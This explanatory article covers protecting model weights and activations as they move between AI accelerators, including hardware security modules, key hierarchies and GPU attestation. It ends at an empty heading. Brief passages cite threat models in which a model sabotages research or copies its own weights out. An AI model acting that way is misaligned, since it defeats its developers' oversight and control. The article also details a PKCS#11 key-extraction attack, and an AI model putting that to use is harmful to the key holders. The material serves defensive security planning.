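# Encrypting weights and activations between AI accelerators: hardware security modules, per-chip keys and protected links

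## What travels between accelerators and who might read it

AI accelerators are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Encrypting the data they send to one another prevents anyone who runs or taps the equipment in between from reading it. The data that matter most are the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate results it computes for a given input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the activations carry much of what the user typed.

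Companies have encrypted disks and internet connections for decades, but chips within a server or rack have mostly sent data to each other unencrypted, because the cables were short, the rooms were locked and encryption at those speeds took considerable resources. One proposed remedy starts with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Each accelerator would prove its identity before receiving a key. A dedicated circuit on the chip would then encrypt the data, and software would never have access to the key.

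### Four ways to split a model

Accelerators exchange data because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the storage that frontier models need for their weights in the terabytes, while a leading accelerator holds a few hundred gigabytes. Training needs several times more memory because it also stores corrections to the weights and their running averages. Engineers combine four ways of dividing the work, and each sends different data between chips. The figures below assume a hypothetical but realistic model with a trillion one-byte weights, 100 layers, and an activation vector of 16,384 two-byte numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, for every token (a word or piece of a word).

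Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications across chips. For example, one step of a layer might multiply the inputs 3, 1, 2 and 5 by the weights 2, 4, 1 and 1 and add the products to get 17. Chip A holds the first two weights and gets 10, while chip B holds the other two and gets 7. They then swap results and add them, so both have 17. This is an all-reduce, one of the collective operations, in which many accelerators exchange or add up data. The weights stay in place, but activations travel constantly. A standard layout needs two all-reduces per layer, so the invented model adds up 200 vectors, or 6.5 megabytes, for each token. With the usual ring method across eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times that amount, or roughly 115 gigabytes for a 10,000-token prompt. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism on scale-up links, the very fast connections among accelerators in one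 server or rack, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

Pipeline parallelism sends far less data. Each group of chips takes a run of consecutive layers and hands its output to the next group, so one 33-kilobyte vector per token crosses each boundary. In training, a correction of the same size comes back. This is little enough traffic for the scale-out network, the InfiniBand or Ethernet that joins servers and racks.

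Some models contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them per token. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips. If a token uses eight experts, its activation vector may go to eight chips, each of which returns a result. This moves up to half a megabyte per token in each layer that has experts. Any chip may need to send data to any other, and the destinations change from token to token.

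With data parallelism, several complete copies of the model train on different text and then average their gradients, the corrections each copy has computed for the weights. Each weight has one gradient, so at two bytes per gradient, each copy of a trillion-weight model produces two terabytes that must be combined with the other copies' gradients at every training step. A common variant saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip, which fetches the other slices just before it needs them, so the weights themselves cross the network repeatedly throughout training. Weights also cross the network in reinforcement learning, where the chips that train the model keep sending updated weights to the chips that generate text.

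What an eavesdropper gains depends on the link. Sharded training traffic contains the model itself. Gradients are nearly as useful to someone who has an older copy of the weights and knows the training settings, and can therefore replay the updates. Activations mainly expose users' data, but they can also help reveal the weights. A single linear layer with weights *W* computes *y* = *Wx*, and anyone who records as many independent pairs of *x* and *y* as the layer has inputs can solve for *W*. Recovering the weights of real groups of layers is much harder because they are deep and nonlinear. Expert traffic comes closest to the single-layer case because the input and output of one small subnetwork both cross the link.

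### From storage to the last switch

Before any of this traffic starts, the weights have to reach the chips. They begin as an encrypted file and travel over an encrypted connection to the host, the ordinary computer that feeds the accelerators. The host decrypts the file and copies it over PCIe, the standard interface between a processor and its add-on devices, into the accelerator's memory. From there the weights and everything computed with them move over the scale-up links and the scale-out network. On a conventional server, with good storage security and no special protection after that, the stages look like this:

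| Place | Readable? | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | No | Only holders of the file key |
| Connection from storage to host | No | Only the two ends |
| Host memory | Yes | The operating system and everything beneath it |
| PCIe | Yes | Any device or probe on the path |
| Accelerator memory | Yes | Code on the chip, and the host if the chip permits it |
| Scale-up links | Yes | Switch chips, and taps on cables or boards |
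| Scale-out network | Yes | Network cards, switches and taps, sometimes in other buildings |

Host memory is the most exposed point. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the operating system, the hypervisor (which lets several virtual machines share a server) and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all read it. An attacker who takes over any of them can read it too. Confidential computing techniques are meant to keep them all out. The processor isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine in a trusted execution environment, and signs a statement of what is running there, called an attestation.

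For systems that must withstand state hackers, RAND suggested a hardware cap on all data leaving the protected area, for instance 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the hypothetical one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, which would make theft by that route very slow. The links between accelerators inside the protected area can't be capped this way because the chips need the bandwidth. NVLink on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, enough to move the whole model in little more than a second. Operators therefore have to either trust the equipment on these links or encrypt the data that passes through it.

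### Who might be listening

An intruder who breaks in over the network and gains administrator rights on the host doesn't need to tap a cable. Encrypting the links therefore helps against this attack only if the host never holds the plaintext or the keys, which is the reason to keep both out of software's reach.

The cloud operator has the same powers legitimately, and more. It installs firmware, configures the switches and decides which machine a customer gets. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, treated the operator as a possible attacker in a 2025 whitepaper on confidential inference. According to elsiejang1, they assumed an attacker who fully controlled every machine in the service, including the hosts that run the protected programs. The two companies were thinking of intruders and insiders, but elsiejang1 points out that the same design would suit a data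 center abroad, where a government might compel local staff to cooperate.

A technician with a probe has minutes or hours alone with the hardware. The tools include a thin board inserted between an accelerator and its slot, a splitter on an optical fiber, and a switch port set to copy traffic. Encrypting the link is the direct defense against this attacker, but the technician may also attack the chip at either end, where the data must be unencrypted for computation.

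A supply-chain saboteur tampers with hardware before delivery. Chip-to-chip encryption protects the data if the tampered part is a cable, signal repeater or switch, because those parts handle only ciphertext, but it doesn't help if the accelerator itself is compromised. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that someone who can modify the chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

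These people differ in resources as well as position. RAND sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and scored each grade on 38 ways of stealing weights, including eavesdropping, side channels and the penetration of physical hardware security. The scores came from experts, who mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but agreed much less about physical access and states. Link encryption matters most against those last two, so the case for it rests on less certain estimates than the case for better passwords, for example. For the top grade, Thiergart and colleagues plan against the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

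They also count the model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. In an online exchange prompted by the same worry, one commenter sketched a scheme for encrypting traffic between chips.

### Keys, nonces and tags

Every scheme for protecting these links uses a few ideas from cryptography. In symmetric encryption, both ends use the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. This is fast enough for bulk data, but both ends must first get the key. Public-key cryptography uses a private key, which never leaves its owner, and a public key, which anyone may see. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

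Key agreement lets two chips establish a shared secret over a line that others are watching. In the original scheme, named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, chip A picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, chip B picks *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup>, and both compute *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which makes it infeasible for an observer to work out the secret values from the public ones. The exchange doesn't verify either chip's identity, so an attacker in the middle could agree on one key with A and another with B, then read every message while passing it along. Chips sign the values they send to prevent this.

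AES-GCM, the usual cipher for fast links, then encrypts the data and lets the receiver detect changes to it. It needs a key and a nonce, which is a number, usually a counter, that must never repeat under the same key. The cipher uses both to produce a stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines each bit of data with one bit of the stream by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

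In the multiplication above, chip A sent the partial result 10, which is 00001010 in binary. If the stream begins 11000110, the chip sends 11001100, and chip B recovers 00001010 by XORing with the same stream. Now suppose chip B sends back its 7, or 00000111, under the same key and nonce, an easy mistake if both chips start counting at 1. The line carries 11000001. An eavesdropper who XORs the two transmissions gets 00001101, which is 10 XOR 7. The stream cancels out, so the eavesdropper learns how the two numbers relate without knowing the key. A repeated nonce also helps an attacker forge messages. Even if nonces never repeat, one key can safely protect only a limited amount of data.

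Encrypting data doesn't stop an attacker from changing it. An attacker who flips the fourth bit of 11001100 turns chip A's 10 into 26 without reading either number. To detect such changes, AES-GCM sends an authentication tag with the data, normally 16 bytes that depend on the key, the nonce and every encrypted bit. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. An old message sent again still has a valid tag, so the receiver must also check that the counter has advanced.

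Systems arrange their keys in layers. A short-lived session key encrypts the traffic on one connection. A wrapping key encrypts only other keys, so a session key can stay encrypted while it passes through a hostile host and is decrypted only inside the chip.

### A wish-list on a forum

In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies would need far more extreme security to stop models from copying themselves out, and mentioned hardware encryption and sign-off by several key holders. One reader who quoted the passage on an online forum asked why hardware encryption would be any better than software encryption.

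Another commenter proposed using dedicated circuits, which can both isolate the sensitive steps and speed them up. Speed matters because people switch off security that slows their systems too much. In the proposal, supervisory code on AI chips would decide which chips may communicate and would allow only encrypted channels, including those over NVLink and InfiniBand. HSMs would manage the keys and send them to individual accelerators, much as pay-television companies send keys to subscribers' set-top boxes. Special hardware in the chip would unwrap and use each key, so that neither the running program nor the supervisory code ever handled it. Access control would then take almost no extra work, because a chip that isn't allowed to read a message would never get the key for it. For example, an operator could set up an inference chip so that only a monitoring model can read its output.

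The first reader objected that someone with physical access to a running server could surely gain full control of it, boot a modified operating system and make the chip release the weights. The commenter replied that phones and game consoles already resist this attack. Their chips run only signed software, and the keys a chip derives at start-up depend on the software it loads, so a modified operating system gets the wrong keys. The reader still thought the effort would do more good elsewhere, for instance in making sure that a model can't read its own memory. The commenter answered that without such hardware an operator must trust every maintenance worker and circuit-board factory, while with it the operator must trust mainly the chip's manufacturer and that firm's direct suppliers.

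This was a sketch in a comment thread, with no circuit and no measurements of the link encryption. Its author expected the first attempts to have many vulnerabilities, probably including forgotten debugging features, faults induced by tampering with the chip's voltage, and a sealed key store that decrypts whatever anyone submits. The author also conceded that code with access to the weights could still secretly send data out through the timing of its messages. Still, the outline compares fairly well with what better-placed people were requesting in the same period.

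### What laboratories and governments asked for

OpenAI's blog post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) lists trusted computing for accelerators first among six security measures. OpenAI wanted GPUs that can prove they are genuine, weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, and encryption for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs, so that only authorized parties' chips could decrypt a model. It explained that a valuable signing key can be kept in a hardware security module (HSM) or offline, but weights must be online and used in computation to be useful, and HSM-like devices support few operations. An HSM can therefore protect a model's encryption key much more easily than the model itself. OpenAI called the technology nascent and said its success was far from certain. The three properties cover weights until they reach the GPU, but don't specify how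 to protect weights or activations when one GPU sends them to another.

The company's hardware chief, Richard Ho, has since called for broader measures, including kill switches in AI clusters and secure execution paths in processors and accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*.

RAND organized its advice into five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. At level 2, which is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, an organization keeps its keys in a key management system and never sends weights over public or unencrypted channels. Read literally, this rule also forbids sending weights over an unencrypted NVLink cable. Level 4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state hackers, and it adds confidential computing with three conditions. The protected environment must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must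 be generated inside it and never leave, and the environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. RAND noted that the GPUs of 2024 did not meet the first condition.

The second condition does not fit well with the forum scheme, in which an HSM makes the key and sends it to the chip. Key agreement partly addresses this, since the chip then helps to create the key that protects the delivery, but a strict reader of RAND could still object to any weight key that exists outside the accelerator. For level 5, which is meant to hold against the most determined states, RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialized for machine learning. That sounds like a sealed device that runs the model, which is more ambitious than one that hands out keys. RAND judged level 5 unattainable at the time. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly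 favored confidential computing as a next step but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit with participants from AI laboratories and government, has produced the fullest response so far to RAND's level 5, which it wants to be reachable by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires accelerators that handle the most sensitive models to cryptographically protect all data on chip-to-chip connections, including NVLink and its rivals, against reading and alteration. The accelerators must also authenticate each other without relying on the host and keep their keys in a secure element that the host cannot reach.

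The draft also requires protection against the host, because encrypting the links between chips does not protect data from it. Data must be encrypted at its origin and arrive at the accelerator still encrypted, so that the host carries only data it cannot read. The chip revokes the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data, and it finishes encrypting outgoing data before restoring that access.

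The task force called for each link between facilities to have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers and validated to level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. It set no comparable validation level and no speed target for links between chips, and it left open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. It judged Nvidia's Blackwell inadequate because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor's protected environment, and because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

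In August 2026, RAND also published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for level 5 sites that only run finished models. It uses strict partitions and data diodes, which let information through in one direction only. Leading companies are still far from level 5. The newsletter writer attacksurfaceai, an outsider, estimates in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that they are at roughly level 3 in 2026.

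Government guidance came later and stayed more general. The security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long included a control for encrypting data in transmission, which the SL5 draft builds on. But NIST's series on hardware-based security covers only ordinary processors. According to elsiejang1, the gap exists because NIST last updated its confidential computing guidance in February 2023, five months before Nvidia shipped the first GPU with that feature.

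In July 2026 NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The threats it describes include insiders, compromised firmware and flaws in accelerators, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The draft's example of interception is a training run that spans several data centers, where attackers can tap the public high-speed networks between them. More detailed American guidance may follow, since the agenda for a workshop NIST (2026) held that July included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework for AI data center security standards. In Europe, the standards body ETSI issued a specification in 2026 whose measures include separate key management for each tenant and decryption bound to particular hardware, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for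 AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

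## How a hardware security module creates, stores and issues keys

Hardware security modules (HSMs) are the standard tool for making and guarding the keys for link encryption. A typical current model, Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7*, is a flat, rack-mounted box that weighs 12.7 kilograms, draws at most 100 watts and answers requests over a network. To use a key, a program sends the HSM some data and a handle, which is a number that refers to the key. The HSM does the calculation and returns the result.

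### Inside the box

An HSM's keys are only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to make them. If a faulty generator can start in only four billion states, an attacker can compute every possible key on an ordinary computer and try each one, even if the keys are 256 bits long. HSMs avoid this by measuring physical noise in a circuit and feeding the measurements to an algorithm that turns them into a long stream of random bits. The Luna can also mix in randomness from a second, external source in case the first is weak.

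The circuits that hold the keys sit inside an aluminum shell full of hardened epoxy. According to Thales, anyone who tries to reach the circuit board will leave visible marks and probably destroy the components, and baffles behind the vents keep out probes. Many HSMs also erase all their keys if sensors detect that someone has opened the cover or that the voltage or temperature has left its normal range.

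Each key has permissions, such as encrypting data, signing or wrapping other keys. Another setting prevents the key from leaving the HSM in plaintext, so it can be exported only when encrypted under a wrapping key, for backup or transfer to another device.

No single administrator should be able to change these settings or copy the most important keys. HSMs can require a quorum, for example three of five custodians, each with a physical token. One common method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a secret into points on a line or curve. To split the secret 7 so that any two of three custodians can recover it, an HSM could pick a random slope, say 4, and compute 7 + 4*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are 0, 4 and 8. Any two custodians can work out the line through their points and read off 7 at *x* = 0. One custodian learns nothing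 about the secret, because every possible secret fits some line through a single point. A quorum of three uses a parabola instead, and real systems use far larger numbers.

The HSM also logs what its users and administrators do, but the log is useful only if those administrators can't edit it. In October 2026 Microsoft announced logs from the HSM hardware itself for its Azure Cloud HSM service. Chawro (2026) presents them in *Azure Cloud HSM Hardware Audit Logging* as an extra layer of evidence about what administrators did.

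### What a certificate covers

Buyers usually judge HSMs by the FIPS 140-3 standard. Independent laboratories test each module against it, and a joint American and Canadian program issues the certificates. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) sets out what each of the four levels requires:

- Level 1 requires ordinary production-grade parts.
- Level 2 adds an opaque cover that shows signs of tampering, and operators must log in.
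- Level 3 requires the module to detect and respond to the opening of covers and doors, resist direct probing and identify each operator individually. People may no longer enter keys by hand in plaintext. They must encrypt the key, use a trusted channel or split it among several people.
- Level 4 adds an envelope that detects tampering, defenses against deliberately induced faults, and multi-factor login.

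The Luna is certified at Level 3, the level the SL5 draft also requires for encryptors between facilities. Level 3 may not be secure enough for the keys to a frontier model. The standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is meant for sensitive but unclassified information, and its stated goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Model weights could be valuable enough to justify a very expensive attack. NIST also cautions that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

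Certificates also lag behind products. Those issued under the older FIPS 140-2 standard moved to historical status on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*), but the validation program still supports the use of those modules in existing systems (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*). In July 2026, 285 modules were in review for FIPS 140-3 and 234 were in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that authorizes cloud services for US agencies.

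The wait matters for quantum-resistant encryption because someone who records a key delivery today might decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Such a machine could break Diffie–Hellman and the other public-key methods now in common use. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 validation records under FIPS 140-3 by December 2026. Only 23 covered the replacement algorithms ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and six of those were for HSMs.

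### A key hierarchy for a cluster

HSMs have little room for keys. Azure Cloud HSM holds at most 3,200 AES keys, according to Microsoft. For large amounts of data, Microsoft recommends keeping only the top wrapping key in the HSM and using it to encrypt, or wrap, the keys below it. A wrapped 256-bit key takes up 40 bytes, so an ordinary database can hold one for each of 72,000 chips in less than 3 megabytes. A thief who copies the database can't decrypt the keys without the wrapping key.

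For a hypothetical site with 1,000 racks of 72 accelerators each, the operator first creates a root key, the wrapping key at the top of the hierarchy. The root key encrypts a wrapping key for the site. An HSM at the site holds this site key so that the root key can stay offline. The site key encrypts a separate wrapping key for each rack.

Each saved version of the model has its own weight-file key, which the operator stores, wrapped under the site key, next to the encrypted file. Each rack also has a link master secret, from which its chips derive the session keys for their traffic. The HSM delivers this secret only to chips that have passed a check. It unwraps the secret internally, then wraps it again under a temporary key it has agreed with the receiving chip.

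| Key | Where it lives | Typical life | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Offline HSM and backup HSMs | Years | Every key below it, if the thief also has the wrapped copies |
| Site wrapping key | HSM at the site | A year or so | Every rack key and weight-file key at that site |
| Rack wrapping key | Database, wrapped; HSM while in use | Months | The link secrets of one rack |
| Weight-file key | Next to the file, wrapped | As long as the file | One version of the model |
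| Link master secret | Database, wrapped; chips in the rack | One job or one day | Traffic within one rack |

An operator could reasonably choose different lifetimes. The damage from a stolen link secret also depends on how the chips use it. If they derive session keys directly from it, the thief can decrypt any traffic recorded while the secret was in use. If they use it only to authenticate a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange, the thief can impersonate a chip from then on but can't decrypt old recordings.

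### Wrapping one key with another

The usual method of encrypting a key is AES key wrap, which the internet standards document RFC 3394 defines. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. The method cuts a 32-byte key into four pieces of 8 bytes and adds a fifth piece with a fixed, public value, the byte A6 repeated eight times. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Join the fifth piece to the first piece of the key and encrypt the resulting 16 bytes with AES under the wrapping key.
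2. Put the second half of the result back in place of the first piece.
3. XOR the other half with a step counter, and use it as the new fifth piece.
4. Do the same with the second, third and fourth pieces, then go through all four again until there have been six passes.

Wrapping a 256-bit key with AES Key Wrap takes 24 AES encryptions and produces 40 bytes, made from the key's four 8-byte pieces and a fifth piece that starts as a fixed value. To unwrap the key, the HSM runs the steps backward and checks that the fifth piece has returned to that value. If anyone has altered the wrapped key, or if the wrapping key is wrong, the check has about a 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of passing.

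AES-GCM could do the same job with less computation, but unlike key wrap, it would need a new nonce each time. Without a nonce, wrapping the same key twice gives the same 40 bytes, so an observer can tell that the two are equal. More seriously, RFC 3394 has no field for a label, so the wrapped key doesn't show whether it is a link secret or a weight-file key, or what its permissions were.

### From ceremony to destruction

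A root key is usually created in a ceremony, where custodians and witnesses meet in a locked room and follow a written script. They check the HSM's seals and serial number and compare its firmware with the certified version. Tampering before the ceremony could compromise the key, so Thales offers a secure transport mode for delivering its units. The custodians set the quorum and take their tokens, and the HSM generates the key. They copy the key in encrypted form to a backup HSM, test that they can restore it, and lock the tokens and the backup in separate places. A recording lets auditors check afterward that nobody made another copy.

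The size of the quorum is a compromise between preventing theft and tolerating lost tokens. If a restore requires three of five tokens, a thief has to corrupt or rob three people. But if three tokens are lost, the remaining two can't authorize a restore, and if the HSM then fails, every file under the root key could become permanently unreadable.

The lower keys need no ceremony, because the HSM can create and replace them automatically. To replace a site key, the HSM unwraps the keys beneath it and wraps them again under the new one. For a thousand keys, this takes 2,000 operations, a fraction of a second at the rates below, and the terabytes of encrypted weights don't need to be re-encrypted. Replacing the site key doesn't protect any keys that a thief has already unwrapped with the old one.

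An operator destroys a key by having the HSM erase it and then erasing the key's backups. Everything encrypted with that key becomes unreadable, including forgotten copies on old disks. This is the quickest way to dispose of an encrypted model, but it does not affect plaintext copies or weights already in a chip's memory.

### Why an HSM can't encrypt the traffic itself

An HSM can run AES-GCM, but Azure Cloud HSM, for example, is far too slow to encrypt all the traffic between chips. Microsoft lists a limit of 10,000 AES operations per second, at 4 kilobytes each, or about 41 megabytes per second. One Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and encrypting that would take about 22,000 instances. Each instance has three partitions and can be up to three times as fast when all three are available, but the job would still take more than 7,000 instances. At the basic rate,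 decrypting a one-terabyte model once would take nearly seven hours.

The fastest Luna model performs 17,000 AES-GCM operations per second. Thales doesn't give the size of each operation, but the module's two 10-gigabit network ports can carry at most 2.5 gigabytes per second, which is 1/360 of the GPU's outgoing NVLink bandwidth. Every message would also have to cross the data center to the module and back.

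Issuing keys takes far less work, because a 32-byte key can protect a great deal of traffic. Demand is highest when the whole site restarts, for instance after a power failure, and 72,000 chips need keys at once. Suppose that for each chip the HSM performs one key agreement, one signature to prove its identity and one key wrap. The fastest Luna performs 22,000 operations per second on P-256, a common elliptic curve for public-key cryptography. If key agreement and signing each run at that rate, and wrapping runs at the AES-GCM rate, the Luna can serve about 6,700 chips per second, or the whole site in 11 seconds.

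Cloud services differ widely. The table uses rates published by Microsoft for its two HSM services and by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, for a cluster of two HSMs of its newer type.

| Task, once per chip | HSM | Rate per second | Time for 72,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 operation | Thales Luna, fastest model | 22,000 | 3 seconds |
| P-256 signature | AWS CloudHSM, two HSMs | 3,000 | 24 seconds |
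| P-256 signature | Microsoft Azure Cloud HSM | 330 | 3.6 minutes |
| Wrap a 256-bit AES key | Microsoft Azure Cloud HSM | 10,000 | 7 seconds |
| Wrap a 256-bit AES key | Microsoft Azure Managed HSM | 2,100 | 34 seconds |
| Create and store a new key | Microsoft Azure Cloud HSM | 1 | 20 hours |

These times are somewhat optimistic. Microsoft measured its rates by reusing a single key, but a restart uses a different delivery key for every chip, and Microsoft says that requests spread over many keys run more slowly. It also advises customers who need a guaranteed rate to count on only one of the three partitions.

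As the last row shows, creating a stored key for every chip during a restart isn't feasible, and 72,000 keys wouldn't fit in the HSM anyway. The HSM can instead compute each chip's key from a master secret and the chip's serial number, using a standard derivation function. It can also avoid a separate signature for each chip by creating one temporary public key for the whole restart, signing it once with an expiry time, and using it in the key agreement with every chip. After these changes, availability is a bigger concern than capacity. If the site's only HSM fails, no chip can get a key, so an operator needs at least two with the same contents.

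### One central HSM or one in every server

According to Microsoft, a program that relies on a central HSM has two options, each with a drawback. It can send each operation over the network and wait for the result, or, if the key's policy permits, it can import the key into its own environment, where the key's protection may fall below FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

Microsoft designed its own chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, and said in April 2026 that it was building one into every new Azure server. Programs on the server use keys inside the chip, so the keys never appear in the server's memory. Central services still manage the keys and set the policies. Microsoft has published the firmware along with an independent audit report. Russinovich and Dighe (2026) promoted the open design again in October in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*.

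According to Microsoft, the first generally available version worked only with Windows virtual machines on certain general-purpose servers with AMD processors, with Linux support to follow. It acted as a local cache, so its keys disappeared whenever the virtual machine rebooted. It did not support confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host's operator can't read, even though the April announcement said that the chip can bind securely to such environments. An AI company that distrusts the cloud operator would want to use the chip with confidential virtual machines.

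With four accelerators per server, the hypothetical site would have 18,000 servers, and each server's local HSM would serve only four chips. After a restart, the central HSM would still have to send every server a wrapped key. Wrapping those keys would take 1.5 seconds at Azure Cloud HSM's rate of 12,000 RSA wraps per second.

Local HSMs also limit the damage from a break-in, since each holds only the keys its own server needs. But there are 18,000 of them to protect from technicians with probes, while a central HSM can sit in a guarded cage. The customer also has to trust Microsoft more, because it designs the chip, writes the firmware and runs the building. Open firmware reduces the need to trust Microsoft's code, but it can't rule out a flaw in the silicon.

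A local HSM doesn't encrypt the links between accelerators either, because it is attached to the host, while NVLink traffic passes directly from one accelerator to another. The session key still has to reach the accelerator's own encryption circuit, and putting the HSM in the same server only shortens the distance the key travels.

### Stealing keys with valid commands

An HSM that withstands drilling and probing can still release its keys to an intruder, because it carries out any permitted command from any caller with valid credentials. Waiting for three custodians to arrive would delay a restart too long, so the service that issues keys needs a standing credential, which an intruder who takes over the service can also use.

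Some of the permitted commands are dangerous in combination. Most HSMs offer an interface called PKCS#11. As Clulow (2003) recounts, its designers wanted a standard way for applications to share portable cryptographic devices, and did not intend it as a general interface to cryptographic operations. Clulow found that a caller could use it to extract a key that is supposed to be secret. Centenaro and Focardi, in *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification*, show the attack in three commands:

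1. Create a new key with permission both to wrap other keys and to decrypt data.
2. Wrap the secret key under the new key.
3. Ask the HSM to decrypt the result as if it were ordinary data.

The HSM returns the secret key in plaintext. Each command is legitimate, and the device keeps no record that the data in the third step was a key.

AES key wrap doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the new key can be used to decrypt single AES blocks, the intruder can run the unwrapping steps on an outside computer and have the HSM do each of the 24 block decryptions.

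Forbidding any key from having permission both to wrap and to decrypt may not stop an intruder. The intruder creates a key that may only wrap, exports it under a second wrapping key, and imports it again as a key that may only decrypt. The HSM now holds two copies of the same key with different permissions, and the attack works as before. This works because the wrapped key carries no trustworthy record of its permitted uses. The intruder can also import a wrapping key whose value they already know, then have the HSM wrap the secret under it.

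The operator protects the root key by forbidding any wrapping of it, except in a backup that needs a quorum. Link secrets and weight-file keys have to leave the HSM in wrapped form, so they need other protections. Current versions of PKCS#11 let an operator restrict a key's export to wrapping keys that a security officer has approved. The HSM can also authenticate a key's permissions together with the wrapped key, so that nobody can change them on import. Centenaro and Focardi propose key diversification, in which the device derives a different key for each purpose, so that decrypting data can't undo a wrap.

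A cluster operator can go further and remove the general commands. The key-issuing service needs to do little more than request a particular rack's link secret for a particular chip. Thales lets customers run their own code inside the Luna, and that code could offer this one command and check the chip before returning the secret. An intruder in the service could then obtain keys only for chips that pass the check, and a burst of requests when no rack was restarting would stand out in the audit log. The custom code would need careful review, since any mistake in it would be inside the tamper-resistant shell with the keys.

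## Checking a chip before giving it a key

An HSM that gives keys only to approved chips has to recognize them from messages alone, and those messages pass through a host that an attacker may control. Each chip therefore needs a secret that nobody can read out, and a way to show it has the secret without revealing it. A serial number isn't enough, because any program can send one. The chip also has to show which firmware it runs, since a genuine chip with compromised firmware could pass the key on to anyone.

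### A secret fused into the chip

Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial GPU that could do this. Nvidia has published only an outline of the process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 and compared them with the company's patents and open-source drivers.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into each GPU's fuses. Only the GPU's security processor, a small isolated processor that handles identity, start-up checks and keys, can read it.

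The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. Each time it starts, the GPU measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the firmware changes. It combines the measurements with its fused secret to derive the attestation key, then signs a certificate for that key with its identity key. If a flaw in the firmware lets someone steal the attestation key, Nvidia can release corrected firmware. The corrected firmware has different measurements, so the GPU derives a new key. The stolen key still belongs to the old firmware, which operators can stop accepting.

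An H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but the measurements are still necessary. Nvidia has signed many versions over the years, and an attacker might install an old one with a known flaw. The measurements would show which version was installed, even though its signature would be valid.

### Five certificates and 64 measurements

A verifier, the program that checks the chip, first has to establish that the attestation key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. It does this with a chain of certificates, each of which is a signed statement about who owns a public key. Gu and colleagues found five in the H100's chain:

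| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's root key | Its own stored copy |
| Model | Nvidia's root key | Nvidia's driver |
| Provisioner | Model key | Nvidia's driver |
| Device identity | Provisioner key | The GPU |
| Attestation | This GPU's identity key | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could present an entirely fake chain in which every signature is valid. The verifier then checks each signature up to the root and queries an online Nvidia service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

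That last check depends on Nvidia's service being available. If all 72,000 accelerators at the hypothetical site restart together, the verifiers need at least 72,000 responses from the service, because every GPU has its own identity certificate. A level 5 site behind one-way data diodes couldn't query the service and would have to import the revocation data some other way.

Once the chain passes, the verifier requests the attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to download the matching reference files from Nvidia. The verifier checks Nvidia's signatures on those files and compares every record with the permitted values, and the GPU fails if any record doesn't match.

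Passing the check shows that the GPU is genuine and runs what Nvidia released. It doesn't show that the release is free of flaws, and customers can't easily judge that because most of the firmware is closed. The report also doesn't give the GPU's location or owner, which matters a great deal for the attacks described below.

### SPDM, message by message

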